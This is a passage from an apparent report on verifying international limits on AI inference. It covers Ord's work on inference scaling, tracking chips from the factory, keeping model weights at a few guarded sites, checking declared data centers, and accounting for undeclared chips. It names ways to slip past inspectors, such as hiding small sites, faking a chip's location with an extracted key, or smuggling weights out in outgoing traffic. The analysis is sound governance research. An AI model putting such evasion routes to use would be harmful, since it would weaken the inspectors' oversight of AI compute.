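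Lowering the limit would soon extend the agreement to ordinary computers. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 336 GB, the combined memory of 14 gaming cards with 24 GB each. INTELLECT-2 would take up 16 GB at the same precision and fit on one card. Scher and Thiergart note that people can already run small models on a laptop, so if such models became dangerous, inspectors might have to monitor laptops.

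### More inference for each answer

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computation per answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers two uses for this extra inference. A company can use it in deployment, to let the model reason longer or make more attempts when a user asks a question, or during training, to produce material for the next model to learn from.

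If most of the growth is in deployment, Ord expects companies to depend less on huge data centers, because inference is easier than training to spread over several locations. Governments would then learn less about new frontier models by watching the largest sites. More companies could also supply the computing power. Ord therefore expects data center monitoring, chip export controls and rules that make cloud providers identify their customers to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

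Extra inference also weakens limits on training computation. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as using 3 to 10 times as much computation in pretraining. If that held for four tenfold increases, 10,000 times as much inference would help as much as about 80 to 10,000 times as much pretraining. In Ord's example, it helps as much as 1,000 times the pretraining, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given that much extra inference performs like one trained with 10²⁷. MIRI's treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a country could comply with it and still get the abilities of the larger run.

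If a normal answer has 1,000 tokens, one with 10,000 times as much inference has 10 million, and a 100-chip site working at DeepSeek's rate could produce about 930 of them a day. A single chain of reasoning that long would take almost six days at 20 tokens a second. To finish sooner, a provider would have the model make thousands of shorter attempts at once and keep the best. Separate sites can do this about as well as one cluster. Ord says the gains from current methods often reach a plateau that no amount of extra computation can overcome, although companies are finding ways to delay it.

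A limit on the total amount of inference is somewhat easier to enforce when each task takes more inference. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much, the same chips can handle only 1/100 as many tasks. A country would need a very large number of chips to use such a model throughout its economy. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few very good answers, which a small site could produce.

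Ord also estimates how much computation a model uses over its lifetime. For a model with *N* weights that learns from *D* tokens and then gives *d* answers of *I* tokens each, the total is roughly

*C* ≈ *N* × *D* + *C*(post-training) + *d* × *N* × *I*

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. A model pretrained on 10¹³ tokens that writes 1,000 tokens per answer therefore uses more computation in deployment than in pretraining after about 30 billion answers. DeepSeek's service would have written that much text in about six months, and a limit on training computation would not count the computation used to write it.

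Ord comes to a different conclusion about inference during training, which counts as training computation and so pushes a model over thresholds such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act. Here he worries about secrecy and speed. The EU's threshold triggers oversight only once a company puts the model on the European market, so the company could keep improving a model internally without outsiders knowing.

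One way for the company to do this is to give a model so much inference that its answers are better than usual, train a new model to give equally good answers directly, and then repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models, and in October 2025 he knew of no company that had used it successfully on them.

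A threshold can only count this inference if someone reports or observes it. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. If rollouts made up the same share of reinforcement learning computation as in INTELLECT-2, 40% of the combined computation could take place at sites that look like inference sites. Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their models can do and how they plan to improve them. Disclosure would work whatever the size of the sites, but it depends on the companies being honest.

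### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should focus on AI chips and track them from the factory onward. One of their three arguments is that a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips, so a search for buildings would miss too much. Even a large amount of power can come from outside the public grid. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 nuclear reactors on its ships and submarines, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

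They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement is meant to control. A rule for every data center above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run a government's classified networks. Most would contain no AI chips, and inspectors would end up looking for chips anyway.

Scher and Thiergart's last argument is that AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 plants, so inspectors could count the chips as they are made. They would also monitor data center construction, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

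Inspectors would first have to count existing chips through declarations and visits. Cameras could then show whether any chips leave a declared site. Inspectors could also roughly locate a chip by timing its replies to signals from servers in known locations. If a reply arrives over optical fiber within 2 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 200 km from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors to existing chips would take one to three years, and that replacing most of the old chips with more secure new ones would take two to five years.

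This approach doesn't depend on large sites. The register would show 100,000 chips whether they were in one building or a thousand, and inspectors could calculate the most inference those chips could run. The agreement should probably set its limit in chips or hours of chip time, because better software keeps raising the number of tokens a chip can produce. Inspections would take longer if the chips were spread across many sites, though. A team visiting one site per working day would need about four years to see all 1,000.

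The bigger weakness is chips that were sold before tracking began. MIRI's lowest estimate of the number already smuggled into China is 100,000, as many as the country in this example has. Even a perfect register would show only where the chips are, so it could support a limit on the amount of inference but not a ban on a particular model.

### Keeping the weights at a few sites

To enforce rules about a particular model, inspectors have to know about every running copy and make sure the rules apply to each one. Scher and Thiergart's most promising way to do this is to keep the weights at a few well-guarded sites. A chip can't run a model without its weights, so inspectors would only have to watch those sites. The developer should protect the weights from the beginning, because a leaked copy is very hard to get back. Scher and Thiergart suggest this may be the only chance to monitor inference.

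The 100,000-chip data center could hold more than 6,000 replicas of DeepSeek-V3 with 16 chips each. If the country spread those replicas over 1,000 sites, inspectors would have to watch all of them instead of one. Weight security therefore works only if the agreement forces companies to keep inference at a few sites that inspectors can watch, usually large ones, rather than putting replicas anywhere they like.

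Even one site is hard to secure. Security is usually meant to keep thieves out, but here the developer or its government might want to move the weights, and the other side would have to be able to check that neither can do so. Scher and Thiergart cite work suggesting that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

The speed of the connection offers little protection against smuggling model weights out of a large site. At 17 bits per token, the data center's daily output of text is about 20 TB. DeepSeek-V3's weights amount to 3.4% of that, so an insider who hid them in 1% of the outgoing traffic could send them all in less than four days. Inspectors would have to check the content of the site's outgoing traffic as well as its volume.

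Scher and Thiergart mention two ways to allow more sites. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, but existing chips may not be secure enough to protect the key. More speculatively, the sites could run most of the model and leave one layer to a central data center. Every token would then need a round trip to the center, and if that took 50 milliseconds, a user could get at most 20 tokens a second, about what DeepSeek's customers got. All use of the model would pass through the center, however many sites there were. But this arrangement works only if no one can reproduce the missing layer, and an operator who recorded enough of its inputs and outputs might be able to train a substitute.

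Once a model's weights are public, inspectors cannot establish that they have found every copy. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, for example, and anyone with a 100 Mb/s line can download them in 15 hours and make further copies. Users can also modify the model with little computing power, so a search for the exact published weights would miss altered versions. An agreement could still ban running the model on the chips it monitors, but it couldn't stop people from running it on other chips.

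Ord thinks weight security may become somewhat less important if companies rely more on inference, because a thief would still have to pay for the computation. That applies to a thief who wants to serve millions of users, but getting the weights is still the main obstacle for someone who needs only a few answers.

### Checking what declared data centers run

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are running. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led by Ben Harack at Oxford, examines how they could do this without learning a country's secrets. The researchers think inspectors could eventually check whether a data center runs only approved models, how much inference each customer uses and whether the provider blocks forbidden topics. They thought none of these checks could be done reliably in 2025.

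The operator would first declare an inference plan that identifies the model by a digital fingerprint, lists the chips that will run it and specifies the kinds of requests allowed. While the chips run, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which serve the same purpose as the hashes in the design by Cankaya and colleagues. Random checks again follow later, in this case at a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. Computers there test the data against the rules, and the inspectors learn only the result.

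The study describes two sources for the commitments. The first is the "confidential computing" features already in some AI chips, including the H100, which can certify which code and data the chips are using. No one has shown that these features would withstand an attack by a government with physical access to the chips. The second is new devices in the data center's network that would record all traffic, much like the network taps described earlier. These devices can use older chip technology, which makes them easier for both sides to inspect. In either case, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

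The Oxford researchers estimate that a crash program could cover a small number of important data centers in about a year. Broader and more reliable coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Building new features into AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the chips and then replace those already in use.

These estimates are much more encouraging if most chips are at a few sites. A crash program that equipped ten data centers would cover every chip in the country with one site, but only 1% of the chips in the country with 1,000 sites. The study's methods are meant to work at small sites too, because it assumes that developers will be able to train models across many small data centers. The problem with having many sites is the cost of equipping and guarding each one.

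The number of sites hardly affects the checks themselves. Rerunning one request in a thousand for a country with 100,000 chips would take about 100 chips. If every site handled the same amount of work, the 3,200 random checks in the earlier example would be as likely to expose one dishonest site among 1,000 as to expose false records when one record in a thousand is false.

Small sites might have a political advantage. Armed forces don't want rivals to know where their chips are, so the Oxford researchers suggest putting data centers in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container, and its owner could then move it to a secret location while the equipment inside continued to report. The researchers say this idea needs much more study.

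### Chips that no one has declared

It is much easier for a country to show inspectors what its declared chips are doing than to prove that it has no others. The Oxford study therefore starts with declarations, which governments would check for missing sites using satellite images, intelligence and data on power infrastructure. This evidence is much less useful for finding sites of 100 chips.

The study's other answer is accounting, which works for sites of any size. If inspectors know how many chips a country has, every chip they verify reduces the number that could be doing something else. Suppose they know the country has 100,000 chips and have verified the work of 95,000. The remaining 5,000 could generate at most about 460 billion tokens a day at DeepSeek's rate, or 5% of the country's total. A treaty that limits the amount of inference could tolerate that much. But those 5,000 chips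 could hold about 300 replicas of a forbidden model, spread across 50 buildings with 100 chips each.

The accounting also depends on a correct total. The researchers acknowledge that secret chip production would make it misleading, although a country that spends heavily on its declared chip industry has less money and fewer engineers for a secret one. They also say that their methods for declared data centers can't prove anything about how other chips are used.

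Inspectors could also look for the results of hidden inference. Scher and Thiergart expect that intelligence agencies could often estimate how capable a country's AI is from its effects on the economy or the armed forces, wherever the chips are. They think two important uses, cyber operations and AI development, would be harder to detect this way.
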